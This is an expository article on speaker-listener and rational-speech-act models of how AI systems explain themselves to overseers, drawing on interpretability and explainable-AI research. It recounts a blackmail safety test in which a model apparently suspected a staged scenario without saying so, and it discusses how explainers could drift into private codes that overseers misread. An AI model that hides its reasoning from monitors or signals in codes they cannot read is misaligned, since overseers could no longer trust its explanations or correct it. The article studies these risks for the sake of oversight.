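# Speaker-listener models of communication applied to AI systems that explain themselves to overseers

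## What is a speaker-listener model of an explanation?

A speaker-listener model treats communication as a game between two players. The speaker knows something that the listener does not, and chooses a message by predicting how the listener will interpret it. The listener infers from the message what the speaker knew. Philosophers and linguists developed such models to account for human conversation, in which people regularly understand more than the words strictly mean. The models also apply to AI systems that explain how they reached their answers. The AI system is the speaker, and the listener is the overseer, the person or model that has to judge the system partly from its explanations.

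The idea that an explanation is always for somebody originated outside AI. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) drew on more than 250 social science publications to argue that designers of explainable AI had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. One of the main findings is that explanations are social, in that explainers fit them to what they think the other person already believes. People also ask why one thing happened instead of another, and they accept one or two causes because a complete account would be endless. A loan applicant who asks why the bank turned her down probably wants to know how she differed from the applicants who were approved. A printout of every number in the scoring model would be complete but useless to her.

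### One explanation, taken apart

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a safety test of whether Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, would resort to blackmail. In a simulated workplace, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a suspicion that the scenario was a test. The researchers then used a separate tool to describe the model's internal activity as it wrote. According to one description, the model was thinking that "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

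In this example, that description is the explanation. The hidden fact it should convey is whether Opus 4.6 internally represented the scenario as staged. If that fact can be found anywhere, it is in the model's activations. An activation is the list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at one layer and one position in the text. The speaker is the verbalizer, a model that started as a copy of Opus 4.6 and learned to turn an activation into English. The message is the English text, and the listener is the auditor at Anthropic who reads it.

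The verbalizer has another listener, a partner model called the reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the original activation from the verbalizer's description. The two models were trained together and make up a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. The closer the rebuilt activation came to the original, the higher the verbalizer's reward, and the auditor had no part in this training. The reconstructor is therefore the verbalizer's *training listener*, the listener whose responses produced the speaker's reward.

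Nobody can check the description directly, because nobody can observe what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked it indirectly by varying how much the situations resembled tests. Descriptions mentioned a test more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the scenarios more realistic. These results support the descriptions as a group, but give much weaker support to any single sentence in them.

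The blackmail test also helps to separate three sorts of text that people tend to lump together as "the AI's explanation".

- A *stated reason* is what Opus 4.6 would have produced if someone had asked it afterwards why it left Kyle alone. The speaker is the system itself, looking back, and nothing in the set-up ties its answer to the computation that actually produced the behavior.
- A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. The model reads its own text back as it goes on, so the text is partly a working tool and can change the outcome. It has two listeners, the model itself and whoever is monitoring.
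- An *activation description* comes from a separate model that reads one activation after the fact. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, stresses the contrast with a chain of thought: the description never influences what the monitored model does.

Chains of thought and activation descriptions can go wrong in different ways. A chain of thought may leave out something the model worked out without writing it down, as seems to have happened in the blackmail test. When an activation description is false, the verbalizer may have made up the detail without any involvement from the monitored model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that this difference matters less than it seems, because in both cases training has produced text that accompanies a process, and readers take the text for a report on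 the process. They compare this with findings in human psychology that people's introspective reports diverge from what governs their behavior. The comparison seems right about the risk to the reader, but the remedies still differ, since an overseer who distrusts a verbalizer can retrain or replace it without changing the model under study.

### Lewis's signaling game

The philosopher David Lewis set out the simplest speaker-listener model in 1969. In the version that *Evolutionary Dynamics of Lewis Signaling Games* uses, nature picks one of *n* states of the world at random. A sender sees the state and picks one of *n* signals. A receiver sees the signal, but not the state, and picks one of *n* acts. Each state has exactly one right act. If the receiver performs it, both players get a payoff of one, and otherwise both get zero. Neither player has a reason to mislead the other, so they only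 have to coordinate.

Suppose a model classifies its task as a test, as real work, or as uncertain, and signals which of these three states it is in by showing an overseer a red, yellow or green light. The model is the sender, and its strategy assigns a light to each state, which can be done in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways. The overseer is the receiver, and its strategy assigns one of three responses to each light, which can also be done in 27 ways. That makes 729 pairs of strategies. A pair that never fails must use a different light for each state, because the receiver can't distinguish two states that share a light. The sender has 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 such strategies, and for each one, exactly one receiver strategy matches every state to the right response, so there are six perfect codes. In general, *n* states and *n* lights give *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 perfect codes, written *n*!, which is 3,628,800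 for ten states.

All of these codes work equally well. Red is no better suited to "test" than green is, and it means "test" only because both parties use it that way. Such a pairing of messages with meanings is a *convention*. A third party who sees the lights and guesses one of the six codes at random will read all three lights correctly one time in six and all three incorrectly one time in three, even though the sender and receiver succeed every time.

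Players can also get stuck on an imperfect code. For example, the sender might show red for both "test" and "real work", and either yellow or green for "not settled". The receiver might answer red with the response to a test, and yellow or green with the response to an unsettled model. The pair then succeeds two times out of three, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The sender has no light that would get the response to real work, and the receiver can't tell which of the two states red means. Game theorists call this partial pooling. Its counterpart in an explanation would be a phrase that covers two situations an overseer needs to tell apart.

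Activation descriptions could also be written in an enormous number of codes that would let the reconstructor recover the activation, and English is only one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in their training objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They steer the two models towards English by first training both on English summaries, and by penalizing the verbalizer for moving far from its starting point. Denamganaï proves the general point for NLAs. If the words of every description are swapped according to a consistent scheme, and the reconstructor undoes the swap before it starts work, every reconstruction score stays the same. A human who reads the swapped text at face value now reads different claims, but the score can't reflect this because it measures only how well the reconstructor recovers the activation from the text.

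A *private code* is a convention of this sort that an outsider misreads or cannot read, though it may look like ordinary English. Lewis's game shows that players can use such a code without lowering their payoff, but experiments with neural networks that learn to play these games are needed to find out whether models will drift into private codes during training.

### Picking a target and rebuilding one

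Researchers who train neural networks to communicate mostly use the *referential game*, a descendant of Lewis's game. A speaker describes a target, and a listener has to recover it from the message. Denamganaï distinguishes two versions by what the listener must do, and this distinction is important for explanations.

In a *discriminative* game the listener picks the target out of a line-up. The speaker sees a target and sends a message. The listener sees the target mixed in with some distractors, and gives each candidate a score for how well it fits the message. The pair wins if the target gets the highest score. A typical training loss for one round is

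max(0, γ − score of target + highest score of any distractor),

which drops to zero once the target beats every distractor by a margin of γ.

In a *generative* game, the listener has to produce a copy of the target from the message alone, rather than pick the target from a line-up. The loss is the distance between copy and original, averaged over many targets. The NLA is a generative game in which the target is an activation, the message is the description, and the loss is a squared distance between two lists of numbers.

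The information a message must contain depends on the game. In the discriminative game, a speaker can describe a blue circle as just "blue" if every distractor is green, but must also mention the shape if one of the distractors is a blue square. The choice of distractors therefore determines which distinctions the language has to express. A speaker who can see the distractors can tailor the message to exclude them, while a speaker who sees only the target has to send a message that will work against distractors in general.

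The generative game has no counterpart to the distractors. The message should bring the listener's copy close to the target, but some details may hardly affect the distance. For example, a user might ask about trademark compliance, and the verbalizer might say the user asked about copyright. If the two topics lie close together in the space of activations, the wrong word adds almost nothing to the distance, but an overseer who wants to know which of the two the user asked about gets the wrong answer. Šekrst and Geld make the related general point that a sentence can contain enough information to single out an activation while giving a false account of what that activation does.

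An overseer is nearly always playing the discriminative game, deciding for example whether or not the model suspected a test, or whether it used the hint in the prompt or worked the problem out. This fits Miller's observation that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, since the other thing serves as a distractor. Often the overseer has only one claim and must decide whether it is true. Denamganaï shows that this reduces to a choice between the claim and its negation. The listener only has to decide which of the two fits the description better, and doesn't need to set a threshold for how well a claim must fit before believing it.

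So the verbalizer's listener in training, the reconstructor, has a different job from the overseer. The reconstructor turns text into numbers and never has to reject a false claim, whereas the overseer's job is almost entirely to reject false claims, without ever seeing the numbers. Denamganaï describes this as "Same speaker, different listener, different game" and relates it to zero-shot coordination, the problem of working with a partner one did not meet in training.

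The same gap can arise without an autoencoder. When a company trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, the raters are the training listeners for the model's stated reasons. An overseer who later reads those reasons may know more or less than the raters did, or may care about different things. When training rewards a chain of thought only for leading to a correct answer, the model itself is the only listener whose understanding affects the reward. Anyone reading an explanation therefore has reason to ask whose reactions shaped it and how closely that listener resembles the current reader.

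### Grice's cooperative speaker and the RSA equations

Unlike Lewis's players, who start with meaningless signals, human speakers start with a language and can convey more than their words literally mean. Suppose a coding agent reports that some of the tests pass. That is true even if all of them pass, but readers will conclude that some failed, because otherwise the agent would have said that all of them passed.

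The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by assuming that speakers cooperate by trying to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear, and that listeners interpret them accordingly. He called these principles *maxims*, and he called an inference that goes beyond the literal meaning an *implicature*. The maxims proved hard to turn into precise predictions, particularly when two of them conflict. The *rational speech acts* (RSA) framework replaces them with a single quantity that the speaker tries to make large. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) presented the first version. The equations below follow the more general statement in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference* (Bergen, Levy and Goodman, 2014), for the case in which the speaker knows the true state of the world.

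Here *w* is a state of the world, *u* is a message (an "utterance"), and P(*w*) is how likely *w* seemed before anyone spoke. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one calculates the right-hand side for every option, then rescales the results to add up to one.

The **literal listener** believes the message and does nothing more:

L₀(*w* | *u*) ∝ ⟦*u*⟧(*w*) × P(*w*)

Here ⟦*u*⟧(*w*) is 1 if the message is true in *w* and 0 if it is false. This listener rules out the states in which the message is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

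The **pragmatic speaker** chooses a message by looking at what the literal listener would make of it:

S₁(*u* | *w*) ∝ exp( α × [ log L₀(*w* | *u*) − c(*u*) ] )

The term log L₀(*w* | *u*) is large when the literal listener would give the true state a high probability. The speaker subtracts a penalty c(u) from this term, which might reflect the message's length or the effort of producing it. The rationality parameter α sets how strongly the speaker favors the best message. At α = 0 the speaker picks at random, and as α grows the speaker comes closer to always picking the best message.

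The **pragmatic listener** reasons about that speaker:

L₁(*w* | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *w*) × P(*w*)

The listener, L₁, applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, and treats the speaker's choice of words as the evidence. It works out in which states this kind of speaker would probably have chosen the message. The modeler can add a second speaker who reasons about L₁, a second listener who reasons about that speaker, and so on, but most applications stop at L₁.

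When an AI system explains itself to an overseer, *w* is the hidden fact about the system and *u* is the explanation. An overseer who is a literal listener believes what the explanation literally says. A pragmatic listener also considers why the system gave this explanation instead of another it could have given.

Suppose a blue square, a blue circle and a green square are on a table. The speaker has one of them in mind and may use one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The three objects are equally likely, no word carries a penalty, and α = 1. The speaker says "blue".

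The literal listener rules out the green square and gives the two blue objects 1/2 each. With costs at zero and α at one, the speaker's equation simplifies: the speaker uses each word in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would then give to the right object. For the blue circle, "blue" earns 1/2 and "circle" earns 1, so the speaker says "blue" one time in three. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" earn 1/2 each, so the speaker says "blue" half the time. The full set of speaker probabilities is:

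| Object in mind | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The pragmatic listener takes the entries in the "blue" column, 1/2 and 1/3, and rescales them to 3/5 for the blue square and 2/5 for the blue circle. The square is more likely because a speaker who meant the circle had a better word available and would probably have used it.

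The listener's preference for the square is mild and depends on the settings. For general α, the square's probability is (1 + 2^α) / (3 + 2^α). This is 1/2 at α = 0, which matches the literal listener, 5/7 at α = 2, and 17/19 at α = 4. Another round of mutual reasoning at α = 1 only raises it from 3/5 to 7/11. If "circle" carries a cost of log 2, about 0.69, the speaker with the circle in mind says "blue" half the time, and the listener returns to an even split. Prior expectations can reverse the preference. If the circle is more noticeable, and so twice as likely as either square to come up, but the speaker still assumes a literal listener with no such expectation, the pragmatic listener gives the circle a probability of 4/7.

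The same arithmetic applies to the coding agent. If the agent can only choose between "some" and "all", and the two situations are equally likely beforehand, a pragmatic listener who reads "some" assigns a probability of 3/4 to "not all".

### Do people reason like this?

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people recruited online. Each saw three objects that varied in two of three features (color, shape and texture) and placed bets that had to add up to 100. The participants fell into three groups:

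- 206 people bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object, which tests the speaker equation.
- 276 people heard that a speaker had referred to one of the objects with a word they did not know, and bet on which object it was. That measures salience, meaning how likely an object is to come up at all, and it supplies P(*w*).
- 263 people saw an actual word, such as "blue", and bet on the object. That tests the pragmatic listener.

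Frank and Goodman used seven arrangements of shared features, set α to 1 and assumed that every word takes the same effort to use. The speaker equation's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the speakers' bets. Salience alone had a correlation of only 0.19 with the listeners' bets, but salience combined with the speaker equation had a correlation of 0.99. The combined model's correlation was still 0.87 after they dropped the cases in which it predicts exactly 0 or 100.

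These figures are remarkable for such a simple model. Goodman and Frank's 2016 review, *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, reports that other groups reproduced the basic result. It also covers how many rounds of mutual reasoning people go through. In most experiments, participants performed at chance when the answer required deeper reasoning, though in one task that was more complex, about 15% of participants seemed to manage it.

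In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) tested how well a simpler listener would do, which the original study had not. Their baseline combines the literal meaning of the word with measured salience and leaves out the speaker. They also found that in about a third of the original items the word fitted only one object, so knowing the word was enough. In about 40%, no amount of reasoning could have helped. Only about 17% were like the blue-square case, in which reasoning about the speaker can single out an object. A model could therefore score very well on these items without reasoning about the speaker.

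Their first experiment had 3,374 participants after exclusions and covered 24 conditions, using pictures of boots, mitts, fish and tables instead of geometric shapes. Across all the data, the baseline's predictions correlated with listeners' choices at 0.89 and RSA's at 0.87. When predictions of 0 and 100 were excluded, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.52. Both differences were statistically significant. In the condition matching the worked example (a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot), listeners who read "blue" chose the blue boot 49% of the time and the blue mitt 51%.

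Two further experiments made this result somewhat less clear. In the second experiment, 64% of listeners picked the blue boot on reading "blue", and in the third, which added a story about disarming a bomb to make people try harder, 61% did. Both figures are close to the 3/5 of the worked case. But the model makes the same prediction for the word "boot", and the share of listeners who picked the blue boot on reading it was below one half, at 45% in the second experiment and 37% in the third. Sikos and colleagues found signs of reasoning about the speaker in just two of their 24 conditions, both involving color words.

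Speakers' word choices contained a lot of information that listeners did not use. When the target was the blue mitt, 94% of speakers chose "mitt" over "blue", and when it was the green boot, 90% chose "green". For the blue boot, 32% said "blue", compared with 6% for the blue mitt. A listener who knew these rates and had no other preference among the objects should therefore have been about 84% confident that "blue" meant the blue boot, and about 87% confident that "boot" meant the blue boot.

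Good scores can also mislead in individual cases. *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task*, a later paper on the same sort of game, describes a listener between the two, who assumes that the speaker picks a true message at random. The paper shows that this listener can solve the easier puzzles without assuming that the speaker wants to be informative, so it recommends asking participants how they arrived at their answers.

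The evidence supports the speaker's half of the model much better than the listener's. People do choose informative words, but it is doubtful that listeners assume speakers do so, at least when the listeners are strangers who see a single puzzle online. An overseer who reads hundreds of explanations from the same system might well learn its habits, but these experiments did not test this. Anyone designing explanations for people should probably assume that readers will take the text more or less literally, and should not rely on them to infer anything important from what it omits.

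### What the model takes for granted

The listener can infer the square from "blue" only if both players understand the words in the same way. Suppose the speaker has swapped "blue" and "green", so that "blue" refers to the green square, the one object to which the listener gives zero probability. More rounds of reasoning will not fix this, because every round builds on the literal listener, who has already ruled out the right answer. Bergen and colleagues relax the assumption by making both players uncertain about what the words mean, so that they work out the words' meanings and what the speaker meant at the same time. This extension helps with ordinary vagueness and unusual phrasings, but it would help with a private code only if the listener had already considered that code possible.

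The listener must also know the **alternatives**, that is, which other messages the speaker could have sent. If the word "circle" is removed, a speaker who means the blue circle can only say "blue", while a speaker who means the blue square still chooses equally between "blue" and "square". On hearing "blue", the pragmatic listener now gives the circle 2/3 and the square 1/3, and so favors the circle instead of the square, although the objects and the message are the same. Experimenters can print the list of permitted words on the screen. Bergen and colleagues, like most people working on implicature, choose the set of alternatives case by case. With an AI explanation, the alternatives are all the texts the system might have produced, and the overseer has at best a rough idea of them. If an explanation does not mention a hint in the prompt, that may be because the hint played no role, or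 because training made sentences about hints unlikely.

Basic RSA also assumes that the speaker knows the hidden fact. Goodman and Frank describe a version for uncertain speakers, who choose the message that does best on average given what they know. The assumption is a serious concern when an AI system states reasons for its answer, because the system may have no access to the process that produced the answer. A listener who assumes it has access will mistake a guess about that process for a report of it.

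Finally, the speaker has to be **cooperative**. The term log L₀(*w* | *u*) builds this in, because it is large only when the listener ends up believing what is true. A speaker who wanted the listener's approval would be maximizing some other term, and the listener's inferences would no longer follow. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, a study with children and adults in the speaker's role, notes that RSA assumes every message is literally true, and finds that listeners interpret the same message differently depending on how capable they think the speaker is. Even an honest omission can mislead a listener who expects the speaker to say everything relevant. An overseer with that expectation would have taken Opus 4.6's silence about tests in the blackmail scenario as a sign that it did not suspect one, but the activation descriptions suggest that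 it did.

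## Do explanations fitted to the listener help the listener?

The RSA equations apply to any message, including explanations, which answer "why" questions. People find some true answers much better than others. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, trace these preferences to the assumptions that "because" reports a cause and that the speaker is trying to be useful to the person who asked.

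### What usefulness can account for

Basic RSA scores a message only by what the listener comes to believe. Harding and colleagues also consider what the listener then does. Their listener chooses among several actions, each with a payoff that depends on the true state. The goodness of an explanation is the listener's expected payoff after hearing it minus his expected payoff without it. This difference can be negative.

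One of their examples concerns a thatched house that burns down during a drought. Bob, whose own roof is thatched, knows about the thatch and the drought but not which of them caused the fire. He considers four possibilities equally likely: the thatch alone, the drought alone, both together, or either one being enough by itself. The fire actually needed both. Replacing his roof is worth 0 to Bob in every case, and keeping it is worth +1 if the drought alone caused the fire and −1 otherwise. Alice can say "because of the thatch" or "because of the drought". Both are true and each rules out one possibility, so they score equally under basic RSA, even though only the thatch bears on Bob's decision.

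The size of the difference depends on how reliably Bob picks the better option. Suppose he takes Alice literally and chooses each action in proportion to the exponential of its expected payoff. With no explanation he replaces the roof 62% of the time. If Alice mentions the thatch, this rises to 73%, and if she mentions the drought, it falls to 58%. So the drought explanation is true and informative, and it leaves Bob worse off than silence. (A Bob who always took the better-looking option would replace the roof in all three cases, so the example needs a listener who sometimes errs.)

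Philosophers usually treat the marks of a good explanation as separate virtues. Harding and colleagues derive five of them from their model:

- **Fit to the listener's interests.** This is the case of the roof.
- **Fit to what the listener knows.** If Bob already knows that the drought contributed, repeating it changes nothing, and Alice does better to mention the thatch.
- **Stability across circumstances.** If Alice doesn't know what Bob is planning, she can imagine him trying to prevent or cause fires in randomly chosen situations. Say 60% of houses face a drought and 10% have thatch. If a fire needs both, changing the roof matters in 60% of situations and changing the weather in 10%, so Alice should cite the thatch. If either is enough, the figures become 40% and 90%, and she should cite the drought. Experiments have found that people also favor the rarer cause in the first sort of case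 and the commoner one in the second.
- **Brevity.** Words take effort, so Alice leaves out a cause that would make little difference to what Bob does.
- **The right level of generality.** A pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. "Because it is red" is more use to someone buying new targets than "because it is scarlet".

The model also allows exceptions to these rules. In one example, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason and wonders whether a forgotten birthday is another. When Alice says "because you were late", she names a cause he already knew, but he can infer that the birthday played no part, since otherwise she would have mentioned it. This inference requires Bob to reason about what Alice left out, and Sikos and colleagues found few signs of such reasoning in their reference games.

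Advocates of listener-independent accounts can accept all this but reply that it concerns how people talk about explanations, while an explanation itself is a set of facts about what depends on what. The philosopher Michael Strevens, whom Harding and colleagues quote, compares studying communicative conventions to an astronomer's study of the atmosphere, which matters because it helps her see the stars. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a sharper objection to Bas van Fraassen's earlier audience-relative theory. They argued that if the audience's interests determine what is relevant, then for a strange enough audience anything can explain anything. Harding and colleagues avoid this by making causation part of the meaning of "because", so the audience's interests can select among causes but can't make something a cause.

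This answer concedes much to the opposing view. Whether the thatch was a cause does not depend on Bob, and the model assumes that the speaker knows the causal facts. The speaker's equation also doesn't require the explanation to be true, so a false cause that led Bob to the right action would score as well as a true one. An AI system may lack accurate information about what caused its own answer, so an overseer first has to check whether the stated cause affected the output, a question that does not depend on the listener. The overseer can then rank the explanations that pass by their usefulness.

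### A clinician and a patient

The basic RSA speaker is enough to show how much can depend on the listener. Suppose a diagnostic system has found the true cause of a patient's symptoms and can name it with a technical phrase or a plain one. A clinician gives the true cause a probability of 0.95 after reading the technical phrase and 0.80 after reading the plain one, which is less specific. The patient gives it 0.50 after reading the technical phrase and 0.90 after reading the plain one.

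With a rationality of 4 and no costs, the speaker uses each phrase in proportion to the fourth power of the probability it produces. For the clinician, this is 0.815 for the technical phrase and 0.410 for the other, so the speaker chooses the technical phrase about 67% of the time. For the patient, with the same facts and phrases, the values are 0.063 and 0.656, so the speaker chooses the technical phrase only about 9% of the time.

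On average, the clinician then gives the true cause a probability of 0.90 and the patient gives it 0.87. If the speaker mistakes the patient for a clinician, the patient's average drops to 0.63. The opposite mistake does much less harm, since a clinician who gets explanations meant for a patient still averages 0.81. A speaker who thinks the two listeners are equally likely and averages their scores uses the technical phrase about 30% of the time. The benefit of fitting explanations to the listener therefore depends on knowing who is listening. The speaker in this case was also given all four probabilities, which someone has to measure in practice.

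### Are current AI explanations pragmatic?

Feng and Tan, in *Pragmatic AI Explanations*, argue that designers have mostly relied on assumptions instead of such measurements. Their first example is again a rejected loan applicant, but this one wants to know what she could do to get approved. She can't learn that from a list of the features that counted against her. "Increase your annual income by $5,000" might help if that is feasible for her, but nobody can follow the advice to "become two years younger." A system that has learned to predict repayment may have no information about which changes an applicant can make.

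Their next example is LIME, a method that scores how much each word or image region contributed to a prediction. Its displays commonly use blue for parts that support the prediction and red for parts that count against it, with darker shades for stronger effects. The designer assumes that readers can tell the colors apart and will interpret them this way, but a colorblind reader may do neither.

Feng and Tan see a subtler mismatch in datasets of human-written explanations. People write these explanations for readers who know that the writer is a person. A model trained to imitate them addresses readers who know that it is a machine, and who may therefore trust it more or less than they would a person.

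In Feng and Tan's terms, an explainer is pragmatic only when it reasons about a listener who is reasoning about the explainer, for example about whether it is informing or persuading. Existing methods resemble the simpler speaker who assumes a literal listener. To remedy this, Feng and Tan suggest that developers show users different versions of an explanation, record how they respond and adjust the display to each user. They also suggest asking annotators to write as though the reader believed that an AI was speaking.

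The color scheme and the loan features fail because nobody checked how a literal reader would interpret them or what she could do with them, which is a more modest complaint than the one about pragmatics. An explainer that models what readers think of it would improve on such checks only to the extent that readers draw conclusions from its choices, and the reference-game evidence that they do is thin. Feng and Tan themselves call it debatable whether modeling that process adds anything to a better approximation of how people read.

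### How people explain, and whether it works

*Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models how people answer "why" questions about a plan. Alice is leading Bob through a small town to buy him a snack, and he asks why they are going this way. Up to four unusual conditions may hold: the main street is closed, Alice needs cash, one of the two stores is shut, or the bank workers are on strike. Bob's beliefs about these conditions can take 16 forms. Alice can affirm, deny or skip each condition, which gives 81 possible explanations, though the model allows only true ones.

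The model first estimates what Bob believes from the turn he questioned and the earlier turns he did not question. It then scores each explanation by how much less surprising it would make the present and later turns. From this score it subtracts a penalty for length and another, the *social cost*, for each statement Bob already knew to be true, because telling people the obvious can seem patronizing.

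Chandra and colleagues asked 100 people which statements Alice should make across 15 scenarios, and excluded five who failed comprehension checks. The full model accounted for 88% of the variation in how often people chose each statement, compared with 51% without the social cost and 73% when an extra round of RSA reasoning replaced the social cost. Participants almost never included a redundant statement, whereas people in a reference game readily mention both the glasses and the hat when the hat alone would do.

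The step most closely tied to the individual listener contributed least. A version of the model that left out the inference about Bob's beliefs, and treated him as knowing of nothing unusual, still accounted for 86% of the variation. A sensible default listener therefore worked nearly as well as a personal one, at least for errands in a town with four possible complications. The experiment also measured only what people think Alice should say, and nobody in Bob's position had to act on it. An overseer might want a lower social cost than Bob does, since rereading a known fact is a minor inconvenience compared with missing an unknown one.

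In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) had listeners act on explanations. Fifty people saw complete maps of a maze-like dungeon and wrote directions to a hidden treasure for a partner who could see only nearby squares. They wrote 1,200 explanations across 24 maps, averaging 21 words each. A language model translated each explanation into a rough program, which a simulated partner tried to follow. An explanation scored higher if the partner found the treasure, and lower the longer the path was and the more often the partner needed a new translation.

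Zhou and colleagues then used these scores to pick a good, a medium and a bad explanation for each map. A separate group of 50 people, who could see the maps, rated the good explanations 1.86 standard deviations more helpful than the medium ones, and the medium ones 2.59 standard deviations more helpful than the bad ones. Both are very large effects. In the navigation test, 150 people who received explanations took paths about 8 steps shorter than those of 50 people who received none. Going from a bad explanation to a medium one, or from a medium one to a good one, shortened the path by nearly 4 more steps. The reductions in path length varied more from map to map than the ratings did.

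Length alone hardly predicted the ratings once the analysis included the simulated partner's score. The writers gave longer directions for maps with many corridors and dead ends, where a wrong turn is hard to recover from, and shorter ones for open maps, where recovery is easy. They did not write more for longer routes. This is good evidence that explanations help when a listener can act on them, and that a simulated listener can identify such explanations. However, the simulated listener only sorted texts that people had written, and nobody trained a speaker on its scores.

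Timing can matter as much as wording when an overseer has several things to watch. *Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to a sequence of alerts, using the example of an operator in charge of firefighting drones. If she already expects strong winds, a brief wind alert is enough and leaves time for a warning about a failing battery. If she doesn't, she needs the longer wind alert, even though it delays the battery warning. The system plans several messages ahead using a running estimate of what the operator believes. This estimate comes from a model of attention, because nobody can observe her beliefs directly.

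### Training an explainer on a listener's preferences

Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, trained speakers to explain image classifiers. The classifier stays fixed throughout. The speaker receives the classifier's internal encoding of an image and produces a short list of claims marked true or false, such as "yellow belly (yes)". The listener never sees the image and has to guess the classifier's answer from the claims. Training repeats four steps:

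1. The speaker proposes four explanations for each image.
2. A score ranks the four. It adds the share of claims that are correct for the image (a correct denial counts 0.4 as much as a correct affirmation) to 0.2 times the probability that the listener gives to the classifier's answer.
3. The ranking yields six pairs of a better and a worse explanation. *Direct preference optimization*, a method that trains a model to favor the better member of each pair, updates the speaker.
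4. The updated speaker writes eight explanations per image, and the listener learns to guess the classifier's answers from them.

The speaker learns only which of two explanations is better, so human choices could replace the score in the second step. The listeners in these experiments were neural networks. The speaker is compared with a "literal" speaker, which is trained with a score that leaves out the listener.

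On photographs of 200 bird species, with six claims per explanation, the listener recovered the classifier's answer 13% of the time from the literal speaker's explanations and 53% of the time from the pragmatic speaker's. On 300 categories of everyday images, with 12 claims, the figures were 34% and 67%. On chest X-rays, with four claims and only two possible answers, they were 85% and 99%. An existing method that adds claims one at a time reached 26% on the birds and 51% on the everyday images, but it did better than the pragmatic speaker when explanations could be much longer.

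Teneggi and colleagues also simulated listeners with preferences. In the X-ray task, a "doctor" preferred clinical findings and a "patient" preferred lay descriptions. The speakers moved towards each listener's vocabulary without lowering the listener's accuracy. In the bird task, a "topic" listener preferred claims about only the head, color and pattern, on the grounds that most people find bills and tails hard to judge.

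It would have been surprising if rewarding a speaker for its listener's success had not made the listener more successful. The test with people is more informative. Forty participants studied five bird species and then identified birds from explanations alone, choosing among the five. Overall, the pragmatic speakers improved their accuracy, particularly the speaker trained for the topic listener. On American goldfinches, people scored 6% with the literal speaker, whose claims never mentioned that the bird is yellow, 52% with the pragmatic speaker and 79% with the topic speaker. Results for three of the species show how well the trained listeners stood in for people:

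| Species | Pragmatic speaker: trained listener | Pragmatic speaker: people | Topic speaker: trained listener | Topic speaker: people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American goldfinch | 100% | 52% | 96% | 79% |
| Wilson warbler | 83% | 60% | 96% | 36% |
| Black and white warbler | 100% | 71% | 87% | 94% |

Teneggi and colleagues conclude that good accuracy in a listener model implies good accuracy in people. These numbers support a weaker claim. The trained listener models chose among 200 species and people among only five, yet the models did better in five of the six comparisons, once by 60 points. The researchers had also picked the five species partly because the models did well on them. Each human figure is based on only about 32 answers, so a gap of about ten points could be chance, but the largest gaps could not.

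The first part of the score checks each claim against facts about the image, but nothing checks whether the classifier used those facts. A speaker can therefore describe a yellow belly accurately when the classifier relied on the bill. On the X-rays, the pragmatic speaker's claims were correct less often than the literal speaker's, so some of the listener's success apparently came with a loss of accuracy.

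### When the listener succeeds for the wrong reason

Listener success is an attractive measure because it requires no theory of what makes an explanation good. For AI systems, the usual version is *simulatability*, which is how well a listener can predict a model's outputs after reading its explanations. Simulatability differs from faithfulness, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes as whether an explanation is consistent with the model's decision process.

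Most recent tests use a *counterfactual* input, one different from the input the explanation was about. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader will expect the model to say that starfish also swim. If the model says they don't, its explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though its answer about dolphins was right.

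A fair test also needs a comparison without the explanation. In the procedure that *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses, a predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the new question, and guesses the model's new answer. It then guesses again with the explanation added. To compare tests of different difficulty, researchers can report the normalized gain:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

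A rise in prediction accuracy from 60% to 80% is a gain of 0.5, because the explanation removed half of the errors. A negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

The simplest way to help a listener predict an answer is to state it. A model that labels two sentences a contradiction might give the explanation "the sentences contradict each other", from which the listener learns the label but not why the model chose it. In 2020, Peter Hase and colleagues addressed this problem, called *leakage*, by checking whether a simulator, a model in the role of the listener, could guess the answer from the explanation alone. They then measured how much explanations improved the simulator's accuracy, separately for those that leaked the answer and those that didn't, and gave the two groups equal weight. If 90 explanations leak and improve accuracy by 30 points, while 10 don't leak and don't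 improve it, the plain average is 27 points and the adjusted average is 15.

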